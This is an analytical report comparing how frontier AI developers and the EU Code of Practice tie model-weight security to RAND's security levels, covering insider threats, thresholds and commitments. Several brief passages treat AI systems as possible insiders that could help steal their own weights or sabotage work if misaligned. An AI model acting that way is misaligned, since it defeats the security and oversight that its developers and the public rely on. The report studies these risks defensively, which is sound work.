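Anthropic may protect its weights against an engineer with access better than its standard requires. Its October 2024 plans would remove employees' lasting, high-level access to the weights, require several people to authorise access, and monitor access both manually and automatically. Anthropic has therefore planned many of the measures that RAND recommends against insiders, although it no longer claims RAND's goal, whereas Google adopted RAND's goals without its measures. Anthropic calls its plans non-binding, so outsiders cannot hold it to them. Its only commitment that covers these employees is a general one to keep improving its protections.

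### How SL4 took the place of ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic sketched its next tier, ASL-4, but it never finished it. The sketch called for security that would make theft prohibitively costly for states, even with help from many employees and the model itself. Anthropic suggested confidential computing, which RAND puts at SL4, and protection like that for top-secret government information, which is closer to SL5. It expected the work to require new research and several years of planning.

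Anthropic also committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it withdrew the general commitment to define tests for the next level in advance, because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Version 2.2 contains little about ASL-4 security beyond the goal of protecting against theft by "state-level adversaries". It requires at least this level of security for a model that dramatically accelerates AI progress.

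Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) stopped trying to define security for future models with lists of controls, which Anthropic considers too rigid. Anthropic prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the risk and which attackers the argument should cover. It still uses ASL-3 as a name for its current protections, and the policy uses RAND's SL4 as shorthand for security against states.

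The policy now has two columns, one for what Anthropic plans to do itself and one for what it recommends to every frontier developer. In version 3.4, which was still in force on 2 December 2026, the columns differ most at the two thresholds where SL4 appears.

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep at least its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against "opportunistic theft" of weights |
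| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use; advice to policymakers | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
| Sabotage important work, if misaligned | Monitoring and public reports on the risk | No security level against theft |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate research in key fields, above all AI | Ambitious security research; central logs of all critical AI development | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |

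The second threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom Anthropic thinks there may be only hundreds. Such a team might well be able to pay for a serious theft, so requiring much more than SL2 makes sense. Google recommends only level 2+ for weapons, but its threshold concerns people with fewer resources.

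The change at the first threshold is less obvious. Version 2.2 required protection against theft by non-state attackers in general for this kind of model, and Anthropic said it would advocate for the whole industry to adopt the same safeguards. The example in the new recommendation is only protection against opportunistic theft, which is roughly SL2. Anthropic still plans to meet ASL-3 itself, so it promises more than it asks of others at this threshold, but less at the two SL4 thresholds.

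Anthropic makes the need for SL4 depend on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible system for enforcing safety across the industry. If two countries had an agreement that each could verify, their developers would not need to treat the other country's government as a threat to their model weights. Security below SL4 could then be enough, provided no other capable state was outside the agreement.

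The condition can also require stronger security. For automated research, Anthropic says a developer should be able to argue that stealing the weights would not significantly improve the chance of causing a catastrophe, even for a team backed by a top-tier state. As with Google's framework, SL4 looks too low for that goal because it is not meant to stop a leading state's top-priority operations.

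Anthropic's recommendation is much stricter about insiders than ASL-3. At the automated research threshold, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Nine months before it first published this advice, Anthropic had narrowed its own security standard to exclude threats from anyone with access to the weights. The two positions are compatible because they concern models of very different ability, but Anthropic would have to strengthen its protections against insiders considerably to meet its own recommendation.

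### Why Anthropic does not promise SL4 alone

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, and that taking those models into account could start a "race to the bottom". But by March 2025 a footnote in its policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent protection. In version 3.0, Anthropic built the whole policy around the concern that competitors might lack such protection.

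Anthropic's argument runs as follows:

1. The risk to society depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If a careful developer stops to build protections while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace.
3. The careful developer falls behind, and can no longer do safety research on the best models or influence how others behave.
4. The world could then be less safe than if the careful developer had continued with imperfect protections.
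5. A developer should therefore promise what it can achieve whatever others do, and press for the rest to apply to everyone.

Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

This candour has some merit, because an honest recommendation is better than a commitment that a company expects to break. RAND's SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people with a veto over product plans, and for slower work throughout the company. Had Anthropic promised to reach it whatever competitors did, it might have broken that promise the first time keeping it became difficult. It had already dropped its promise to define ASL-4 on time.

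But the argument is better suited to pausing than to security, because a pause gives competitors time to catch up, while protecting model weights stops them from catching up by theft. If Anthropic fears that less careful developers will take the lead, it has more reason to keep them from getting its best model. The argument still has some force because SL4 would slow Anthropic's work, but the company would get part of the benefit regardless of what others do.

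The argument also fits poorly with Anthropic's account of its own influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. This is one executive's anecdote, but if the effect is as strong as he believes, a company that reached SL4 alone would put pressure on the others to follow. Anthropic lists setting an example among the ways it will promote its recommendations, but it doesn't promise to set one by reaching SL4 alone.

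The policy does commit Anthropic to more in certain situations, depending on whether Anthropic or its competitors have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has reached the automated research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations, and delay its work if necessary |
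| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its work if necessary |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two commitments don't cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic has no obligation to delay its work until it reaches SL4. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies. Companies keep their security secret, so strong evidence of how well every competitor protects its weights would be particularly hard to get.

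Anthropic has put some limits on how it can use the argument that others are taking similar risks. If it goes ahead with a risky model largely for that reason, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report justifying the decision. The report must also compare Anthropic's protections with its competitors' and describe what it has done to press for regulation. These rules make the reasoning more visible, but they don't set a minimum level of security.

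### The threshold in November 2026

Anthropic said on 10 November 2026 that it had met the automated research threshold, the more demanding of the two that call for SL4. Under Anthropic's version 3.4, either of two findings is enough. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several parts:

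- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. The normal rate means both what it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to the research.
- The automation of research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

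Twice the rate means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Because gains multiply from year to year, two such years in one would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the work does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

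Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.0 referred only to a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in capabilities, not researchers' output. Version 3.4 added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools merely made up for a slowdown from other causes.

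The statements of November 2026 show how much depends on the word "expect".

| Date | Who | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | METR | Anthropic's models of mid-July may already have crossed its early warning threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic | The company has met the threshold, based on expected progress |

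METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about how close they were to the point at which Anthropic's policy calls for more caution.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement of 10 November, made in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share offering. An earlier amendment had said only that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. The November amendment based its finding on future models and the company's overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner points out that this is compatible with the finding on Mythos 5.2, because that finding concerns a single model, while the November one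 concerns the direction of the company's research.

A threshold based on expectations suits SL4 well because a company can't hire 100 security specialists and rebuild its data centres in the week after a model turns out to be dangerous. It needs the warning before the model exists. Google's threshold for accelerated research gives less notice, since a model reaches it only after speeding up research. But an early warning helps only if the company acts on it, and Anthropic's policy does not oblige Anthropic to reach SL4 by any date.

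### What security Anthropic claimed and planned

Anthropic did not give a security level in the sentence announcing that it had met the threshold. Its plan for this point requires "moonshot" research projects, which explore unconventional ways to reach unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched these projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. Starting this research does not by itself protect any weights.

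Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, nearly three months early, the company also finished another part of the plan, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. The goal was for the system to match or beat everyone in Anthropic's public reward programme combined. This work addresses misuse by customers and would not prevent theft of the model.

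Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats weight security partly as a way to block misbehaving AI systems inside the company. That fits Anthropic's 2023 view that security at this level should hold even if the model helps the thief. RAND's attacker classes do not include the model.

The clearest statement about security came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic delayed the work mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company had decided to require a higher standard than it had at the time.

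Unusually, Anthropic was admitting that its security in November was not good enough for the model it planned to train next. It was also willing to delay alone, something it describes as dangerous in its collective-action argument. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The policy did not require the delay, but it leaves Anthropic free to pause whenever it sees fit.

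In the passage about the delay, Amodei does not say which attackers the new standard should stop, and he mentions no RAND level. The standard is unlikely to be SL4 by January. In 2024, RAND thought companies would need about a year for its urgent priorities, most of which come from SL3. Six weeks is long enough to remove unnecessary access or finish a project already well advanced, but not to build most of what RAND lists at SL4 from scratch. If the December 2026 press reports were right that Anthropic was at or just below SL3, its security was at least one level below the SL4 it recommends to the industry at a threshold it had already met. Anthropic disputes the basis of those reports and has not published its own level.

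*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) welcomes Amodei's essay but says it does not go nearly far enough. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. Anthropic's policy also treats industry-wide enforcement as the best solution, but Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

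## Which other developers use RAND's levels

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to explain how they would keep severe risks within limits. Their measures were to include "robust security controls for unreleased model weights", according to the text quoted in METR's first comparison of safety frameworks. RAND published its final report the same month, but the companies did not agree on RAND's scale, or any other, for judging whether controls were robust.

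Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since tied some of their thresholds to RAND's levels by name. None of the nine other developers graded below has done so, though Microsoft and Magic, a start-up that builds AI models for programming, cite RAND's report. xAI and the Emirati company G42 describe attackers in terms similar to RAND's, and the other five do neither.

### Four grades of adoption

Each developer gets the highest grade it qualifies for:

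- Named level: the developer ties at least one capability threshold to a RAND level by name.
- Cited source: the developer cites RAND's report on model weights as a basis for its security, but no particular level.
- Similar attackers: the developer does not cite the report, but it specifies which kinds of thief its security should stop, in terms close to RAND's classes.
- No link: the developer does none of these things.

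The grades measure whether developers use RAND's vocabulary, not how secure the developers are. Searching a framework for the word "RAND" is not enough to assign a grade, because the word can appear in other contexts. For example, xAI (2025) thanked experts at RAND for helping to identify the critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons, which is unrelated to protecting model weights.

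Five of the grades come from the companies' own documents: Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, and xAI's latest framework (2026). The others come from METR's December 2025 comparison, so a later revision could change them.

| Developer | Document and date | Words or finding that decide the grade | Grade |
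|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2026 | Lists RAND's report, by title, among its examples of "existing best practice" | Cited source |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy, as quoted in December 2025 | Security measures "based on recommendations in RAND's" report | Cited source |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 June 2026 | "sophisticated non-state actors, insider threats, state-sponsored actors" | Similar attackers |
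| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework, as quoted in December 2025 | Four levels of its own; the highest resists "concerted attempts with support from state programs" | Similar attackers |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | A security programme "aligned with ISO 27001, 27017, 27018, and 27701" | No link |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, 7 April 2026 | Protection from "internal and external threat actors" | No link |
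| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, as listed in December 2025 | Measures to "prevent unauthorized access to model weights" | No link |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, as quoted in December 2025 | Lists risks such as "malware, phishing, denial-of-service, insider threats" | No link |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework, as listed in December 2025 | METR finds no measures to secure weights | No link |
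| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, as listed in December 2025 | METR finds measures to secure weights | Not graded |
| Mistral | None in METR's list | – | Not graded |
| Chinese developers | None in METR's list | – | Not graded |

G42 also numbers its levels, so a reader could easily confuse them with RAND's and badly misjudge what the company is promising. RAND's SL2 should stop a lone professional with a budget of up to $10,000. G42's level 2 should make it "highly unlikely" that any malicious organisation could obtain the weights, and G42's examples include state-sponsored ones. That is more than RAND expects even of SL4, although G42 calls its level 2 safeguards "intermediate". G42's levels 3 and 4 are both meant to resist concerted attempts with state support, so it is hard to tell what the top level adds.

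### Microsoft, the closest adopter

Microsoft first tests its most advanced models for general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering. Models with frontier capabilities then get a deeper assessment, which rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical for each of five capabilities: help with weapons, help with cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

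Microsoft bases a model's security on the model's rating before safeguards are added. This makes sense because a stolen copy wouldn't have Microsoft's filters, so a model could be safe enough to sell with them and still need strong protection against theft.

If the risk is high for any of the five capabilities, Microsoft gives the model security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". This is very close to RAND's goal for SL3, which is to likely thwart "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". Unlike Anthropic's ASL-3, Microsoft's standard makes no exception for employees who can reach the weights. Microsoft's examples of measures include letting only core research, safety and security teams access the most capable models' weights, encrypting the weights, and staging attacks that imitate the methods of the relevant thieves. The examples don't include RAND's numerical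 limits.

For weapons, Microsoft's goal is slightly more demanding than the Security Level 2+ that Google recommends. In the version that METR quoted, a model reaches high risk if it meaningfully helps someone with a science or engineering education make a known weapon. Google had broadly this kind of person in mind when it argued that SL3 was unnecessary.

Microsoft does not specify an attacker for models at critical risk. It promises its "highest level" of safeguards and expects them to include hardened workstations and physical limits on how much data can pass between the weights and the outside world. RAND introduces hardware limits on outgoing data at SL4, and Google once used similar workstations to define a tier that it compared with SL4. Microsoft therefore seems to be planning for state attackers, but it has not committed to stopping them. It acknowledges that security for such models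 needs more work and investment.

Microsoft lists RAND's report as one of five examples of best practices, alongside two publications from the US standards agency NIST, and promises to apply such practices only "as relevant and appropriate". The citation alone therefore commits Microsoft to very little. Microsoft's statement about cybercrime groups and insiders is more useful to outsiders because an auditor could test it.

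### OpenAI's controls and certificates

OpenAI has two overlapping documents. The older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. OpenAI wrote the newer Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements, and uses it as its published framework under California law and as a public summary for the EU's Code of Practice.

The newer document describes OpenAI's security in terms of certificates and audits. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and the three related standards that OpenAI follows cover cloud services and personal data. A SOC 2 Type II audit checks whether a company's controls worked as described over several months. For example, if a company says it reviews staff access every quarter, the auditor checks whether it did. The auditor does not normally estimate whether ten skilled criminals with $1 million could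 steal a particular file.

OpenAI also lists specific controls, several of which resemble measures that RAND recommends at SL3.

| OpenAI's control | Nearest RAND measure | What OpenAI leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people as one of the access controls on weights | Two people approve changes to sensitive code (SL3) | How many people, and for which kinds of access |
| Monitored interfaces to the weights, with limits on the rate of use | Interfaces that make copying hard (SL3) | What the limits are |
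| Sealed-off environments for running models, with outgoing traffic restricted by default | Limits on outgoing data, as one option (SL3) | How much can leave, and who can make exceptions |
| Screening of employees and contractors, and monitoring for unusual activity | Insider threat programme, with repeated screening (SL3) | How thorough the screening is, and how often it happens |
| Test attacks by internal and external teams | Outside test (SL2), or an elite team with code and credentials (SL3) | Which attackers the testers imitate |

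Google adopts RAND's goals but not its measures. OpenAI lists measures without stating a goal. It has a heading for insider threats but doesn't specify which outside attackers its security should stop. An outsider can therefore ask whether OpenAI has a particular control, but has no stated goal for judging whether the controls together are sufficient.

The newer framework does not link security to capability either. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by how much they could help with cyberattacks or weapons, but its security chapter describes the same controls for all of them. The Preparedness Framework partly makes this link. According to the passages METR quotes, OpenAI requires six kinds of security practice, including access management and supply chain security, for models that reach its "High" threshold. For "Critical" models, it requires further safeguards during development and expects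 to update the framework before it has such a model.

OpenAI's approach has two advantages. Accredited outsiders issue its certificates, whereas no developer appears to have had an outsider confirm a RAND level, and business customers already know how to read a SOC 2 report. But the certificates don't establish whether OpenAI meets SL3, because a company could hold all of them and still fall short of it.

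### How xAI's standard changed

In December 2025, xAI said that its security was "sufficient to prevent" the theft of critical model information by "a motivated non-state actor". This was a stronger claim than RAND makes for SL3, which it expects only to be likely to thwart such attackers. xAI's wording could also cover the few private groups with a state's resources, which Anthropic excludes from its own standard.

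xAI supported the claim with three practices: encrypting the weights, limiting access by job role, and watching for unauthorised transfers in real time. All three are sensible, but many companies with much weaker security could say the same.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, written in 2025 when xAI first made the claim, calls the claim implausible. The article suggests that xAI could support it by letting an auditor comment publicly on its security, publishing redacted results of test attacks, or at least explaining why it believed the claim.

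The article also cites two incidents. On the day xAI made the claim, the press reported that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with its chatbot, Grok. A week later, xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, said an engineer had downloaded the company's entire code base. The first incident shows carelessness with data but is weak evidence about whether someone could steal the weights. The second is better evidence, because SL3 should stop insiders like this engineer from taking files they are trusted with. But code and weights can have different protections, so he may not have been able to take the weights too.

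xAI dropped the claim in its framework of June 2026. It now promises to maintain a documented "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its protections are designed for, and to review it at least once a year. The attackers include insiders and state-sponsored groups as well as sophisticated non-state ones.

xAI's 2026 promise lists more attackers than its 2025 claim but is weaker, because xAI can keep it by maintaining the document, whether or not the protections work. Evidence that a criminal group had stolen the weights would have disproved the 2025 claim. "State-sponsored" is also very broad, since RAND separates a state's routine operations from its top-priority ones and xAI does not specify which it means. Still, the new wording is more honest if xAI could not support the old claim.

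The 2026 framework is more specific about xAI's security standards. xAI bases its security on NIST 800-171, the contractor rules that RAND includes in its SL3 benchmark, and undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits. It has therefore adopted part of what RAND recommends without citing RAND's report.

### Meta and the release of weights

Meta has been the largest American company to let others modify its frontier models, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*. Once Meta has published a model's weights, no one needs to steal them, so RAND's scale no longer applies to that model.

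Meta needs good security before it knows how dangerous a model is, because theft would take away its option to withhold the model. Suppose Meta plans to publish a model in a month, and a thief copies the weights today. If tests later show that the model is harmless, the thief has gained access only a month early. But if they show that it could help a small group make a biological weapon, canceling the release won't keep the weights from the thief.

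Meta's framework fits this reasoning only partly. Meta rates a model before adding safeguards, and the rating determines the security.

| Risk | Security for the weights |
|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Depends on how Meta plans to deploy the model |
| High | Stricter access controls and other protections against theft and tampering |
| Critical | Stricter access controls, as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |

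The qualification about cost appears only at critical risk, where theft would do the most harm. Meta's first version, from February 2025, had the same qualification, so it is probably deliberate. Meta may be acknowledging that no company can promise perfect security against the strongest attackers, but RAND acknowledges this by stating how likely each level is to work and against whom, without making the level depend on what the company can afford.

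The 2025 version was also more specific about access, limiting the weights of high-risk models to a core research team and those of critical-risk models to a small number of experts. The 2026 version refers only to "heightened access controls", which named executives oversee at the critical risk level. However, Meta added a promise to include an overview of its weight security in the reports it publishes with new models. Outsiders may eventually learn more from those reports than from the framework.

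Meta argues that strict limits on access to a critical-risk model are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developing a model takes a larger team. RAND also found that its SL3 restrictions hinder research. In 2025, Meta's policy was to stop developing a critical-risk model. Since April 2026, it has allowed development to continue once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, but it does not explain how a team could keep working with so little access.

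Meta's tests depend on how it plans to release a model. If it might publish the weights, it assumes that attackers will train the model further, and it trains the model on dangerous subjects itself to estimate the most an attacker could achieve. This is the right test, and it should make any high-risk model hard to publish, since few safeguards would survive further training.

Theft of model weights may matter more to Meta than it used to. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta judged a new model's risks acceptable for release in Meta AI, its own assistant. If people can use a model only through Meta's products, Meta has to protect the weights for as long as the model is dangerous, as OpenAI or Google would.

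### Strong security without RAND's vocabulary

Amazon and Magic show that a developer's grade is a poor guide to its security. Magic cites RAND and promises to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers and eventually for states. The two measures METR quotes are separation between parts of the company and stronger controls on access to weights and code. Magic will apply them only when it sees evidence that its models are proficient in dangerous areas such as cyberattacks or AI research.

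Amazon does not cite RAND or rank attackers, but it describes controls that it already has, many of them in detail:

- Engineers need membership of a special permission group and a hardware security token to work with model systems or data.
- Some sensitive operations require two people.
- Amazon checks new employees' backgrounds where local law allows, and then monitors their access to sensitive resources for unusual patterns.
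- The people who build and run its data centres cannot log in to the services that run there.
- Amazon keeps records of physical access to its data centres for at least ten years.

RAND recommends hardware tokens at SL2, and background checks and monitoring for insiders at SL3. Amazon also says the machines it uses for AI have "confidential computing properties". RAND puts confidential computing at SL4, but Amazon does not say whether its version meets RAND's description.

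A company with a few SL4 measures is not necessarily at SL4, because a thief needs only one weak point. Still, an outsider learns more about Amazon's actual defences from this list than about Magic's from its reference to RAND. Amazon says it is designing more advanced security for models that reach its capability thresholds, but it does not say which attackers that security should stop.

### What comparative studies found

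METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR found eight elements that the three frameworks shared, including a commitment to protect weights against "increasingly sophisticated adversaries" as models became more capable. The three companies therefore already shared the general idea behind RAND's scale, although they expressed it differently.

By December 2025, METR was comparing twelve companies' safety frameworks and recording whether each element was present. Its finding that eleven of them had measures to secure model weights is reliable but broad, because METR counted Cohere's general list of protections in the same way as Google's recommendation of SL4. The quotations METR included are more informative, but at least half the companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and xAI) have since revised their frameworks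 or added new ones. Microsoft has kept its sentence about cybercrime groups and insiders, while Meta has replaced the access limits that METR quoted.

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including frameworks and model cards, for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the third draft of the EU's Code. They found such passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

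The mapping shows that much of the draft had some precedent in the industry, but the researchers did not judge whether the companies would comply with it. A vague sentence about access control could count as relevant to a demanding measure. The mapping was also soon out of date, because the final Code appeared the same month.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) goes further and judges the quality of what companies wrote. In at least one case it measures a company's framework against RAND's scale, noting that the framework does not specify security measures broadly in line with SL2, SL3 or SL4. It says that the security controls in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are only illustrative examples. OpenAI's 2026 framework partly answers this criticism by describing controls that the company says are in place, although it still gives no numbers and calls the list "non-exhaustive".

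## RAND's levels in the EU Code of Practice and other government documents

The December 2024 draft of the EU's Code of Practice set RAND's SL3 as the minimum security level for every company that signed as a provider of the most advanced AI models. The March 2025 draft loosened this requirement, and the final text in July left it out. Under the final Code, each company decides which attackers to defend against. It then applies a common list of protections, or substitutes for them, and tells the regulator how closely its protections match outside guidance such as RAND's report.

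### Why companies sign the Code

The AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models in this category (CSET, 2025).

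The Code spells out what "adequate" involves. Signing is voluntary, but EU regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply with the Act, while other companies must show compliance another way. When CSET wrote in July 2025, Meta had said it would not sign, and OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic had voiced support.

Independent experts wrote the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, which covered the security of model weights. About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Siméon Campos says in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* that the participants included RAND, METR and all the Western frontier developers, and that model providers had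 more than ten workshops. The drafters could therefore consult people who knew the scale well, though RAND's participation doesn't show that it proposed the SL3 floor.

### How the floor appeared and disappeared

| | First draft (Nov 2024) | Second draft (Dec 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers to stop | Not specified, apart from screening for insiders | Well-resourced non-state groups and insiders | The same, with AI systems as possible insiders | The company decides, within broad categories |
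| Use of RAND's scale | None | "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark" | "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" | RAND's report is an example of guidance for comparison |
| Protection against states | Not specified | Encouraged, at SL4 or above, for companies that expect such attacks | Higher goals, such as SL4 or SL5, as the detailed measures specify | Required if the company expects such attacks |
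| What to protect besides the weights | Information needed to train or use the model | Unreleased algorithmic insights and similar assets | Algorithmic insights, training data and training code | Physical infrastructure |

The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) announced the first draft on 14 November. The draft called for companies to match their security to the danger of the model. It gave examples of protections, such as access controls and outside reviews, but no standard for judging whether they were strong enough. The drafters asked readers which cybersecurity standards should apply at each level of risk.

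Respondents had wanted more concrete safeguards, so five weeks later the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* specified a level of security that its drafters considered appropriate. They said they expected feedback on it.

The level the drafters chose was ambiguous. The literal meaning of "benchmark" was RAND's whole list of recommended measures for SL3. But the drafters also wrote their own, much less detailed list, which would have been unnecessary if they had meant companies to follow RAND's. They may therefore have used "benchmark" to mean "level".

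The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed this ambiguity by referring to RAND's "security goal". A company would have needed the ability to stop criminal groups and insiders, but could have chosen how. The words "or equivalent" would also have let it use a different scale, provided the protection was as strong. Google had made the same change from benchmarks to goals in its framework five weeks earlier, though this doesn't show that the drafters copied it. The third draft's minimum security requirement also appeared in METR's template for developers.

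Both drafts applied the floor to every model with systemic risk, regardless of the model's capabilities. This was far stricter than the developers' own policies. Google, for example, recommended SL3 or higher only for its AI research thresholds. If Google had signed a Code with the SL3 floor, it would have needed SL3 even for models that reached none of its thresholds.

### How the final Code works

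The Future of Life Institute's online *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the final wording, along with a statement from the chairs and vice-chairs. A company that signs the code has three main tasks for securing model weights.

1. **It names the attackers (Measure 6.1).** The company writes a "Security Goal" that specifies whom its protections are meant to stop. The goal must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The company must take into account what its models can do now and what it expects them to be able to do.
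2. **It applies the protections (Measure 6.2).** Appendix 4 lists them in pairs, each with an objective and a way to achieve it. A company may replace the listed method with another that achieves the same objective.
3. **It reports to the AI Office (Measure 7.3).** The AI Office is the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. The company describes its Security Goal, all its protections and how they meet the goal, and justifies any substitutes. It must also describe how far the protections align with international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report".

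One objective in Appendix 4, for example, is to prevent anyone from copying weights to devices the company does not manage. The method listed for it is to control access to every machine that stores weights and raise an alert if someone copies them elsewhere. A company might instead keep the weights on a network that unmanaged devices cannot join, and explain to the AI Office why this works equally well.

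This is close to the published control mapping that would let outsiders check a developer's claim to a RAND level, but the company maps its controls against the Code's list and shows the result only to the regulator. The Code is stricter than Google's framework, which lists the protections at each level only as examples. A signatory can replace a protection in Appendix 4 but must still meet the objective.

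RAND's report has a small role here because it is only an example. A company can answer the question about alignment by citing an ISO certificate, without mentioning RAND. It can also report that its protections align poorly with SL3, because the duty is to describe the extent of the alignment. But if a company's Security Goal includes criminal groups, the mention of RAND gives an AI Office official a natural reason to ask which of RAND's SL3 measures the company lacks and why.

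The timing is less helpful, because a company does not have to give the AI Office its report until it puts the model on the market, but thieves can steal the weights as soon as training has produced something useful. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, but need not include the description of security under Measure 7.3. The AI Office might therefore first read about a model's protections three weeks after the model's release.

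### When the security rules stop applying

The final Code exempts a model from all its security rules if anyone can download the weights of a more capable model. The second draft had no such exemption. The exemption is sound, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. It is also better than Google's rule, which can apply even when the other model's weights have not leaked.

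Comparing the models can be difficult, because a closed model could be worse than a public one at most tasks but better at designing toxins. The exemption refers only to "capabilities" in general, so a company could argue that such a model is inferior overall. An official would have good grounds to disagree, because the security rules' stated purpose is to keep the risk from theft acceptable, and stealing this model would add a danger that the public model does not pose.

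Companies can also introduce the protections in stages as a model becomes more capable during its development. The second draft would have applied the measures from before training began.

### The attackers compared with SL3

Measure 6.1 has the same broad categories of attacker as SL3, but it leaves their strength open.

| | RAND's SL3 | The final Code's Measure 6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who do not work for a state | Up to about ten experienced professionals with $1 million | Must be in the goal, at whatever strength the company chooses |
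| Insiders | Included, even senior research staff | Must be in the goal, but the company can specify which ones |
| States that target the company | Not included | Included if the company expects them |
| How well the protection should work | "can likely thwart" them | It is "intended to protect against" them |

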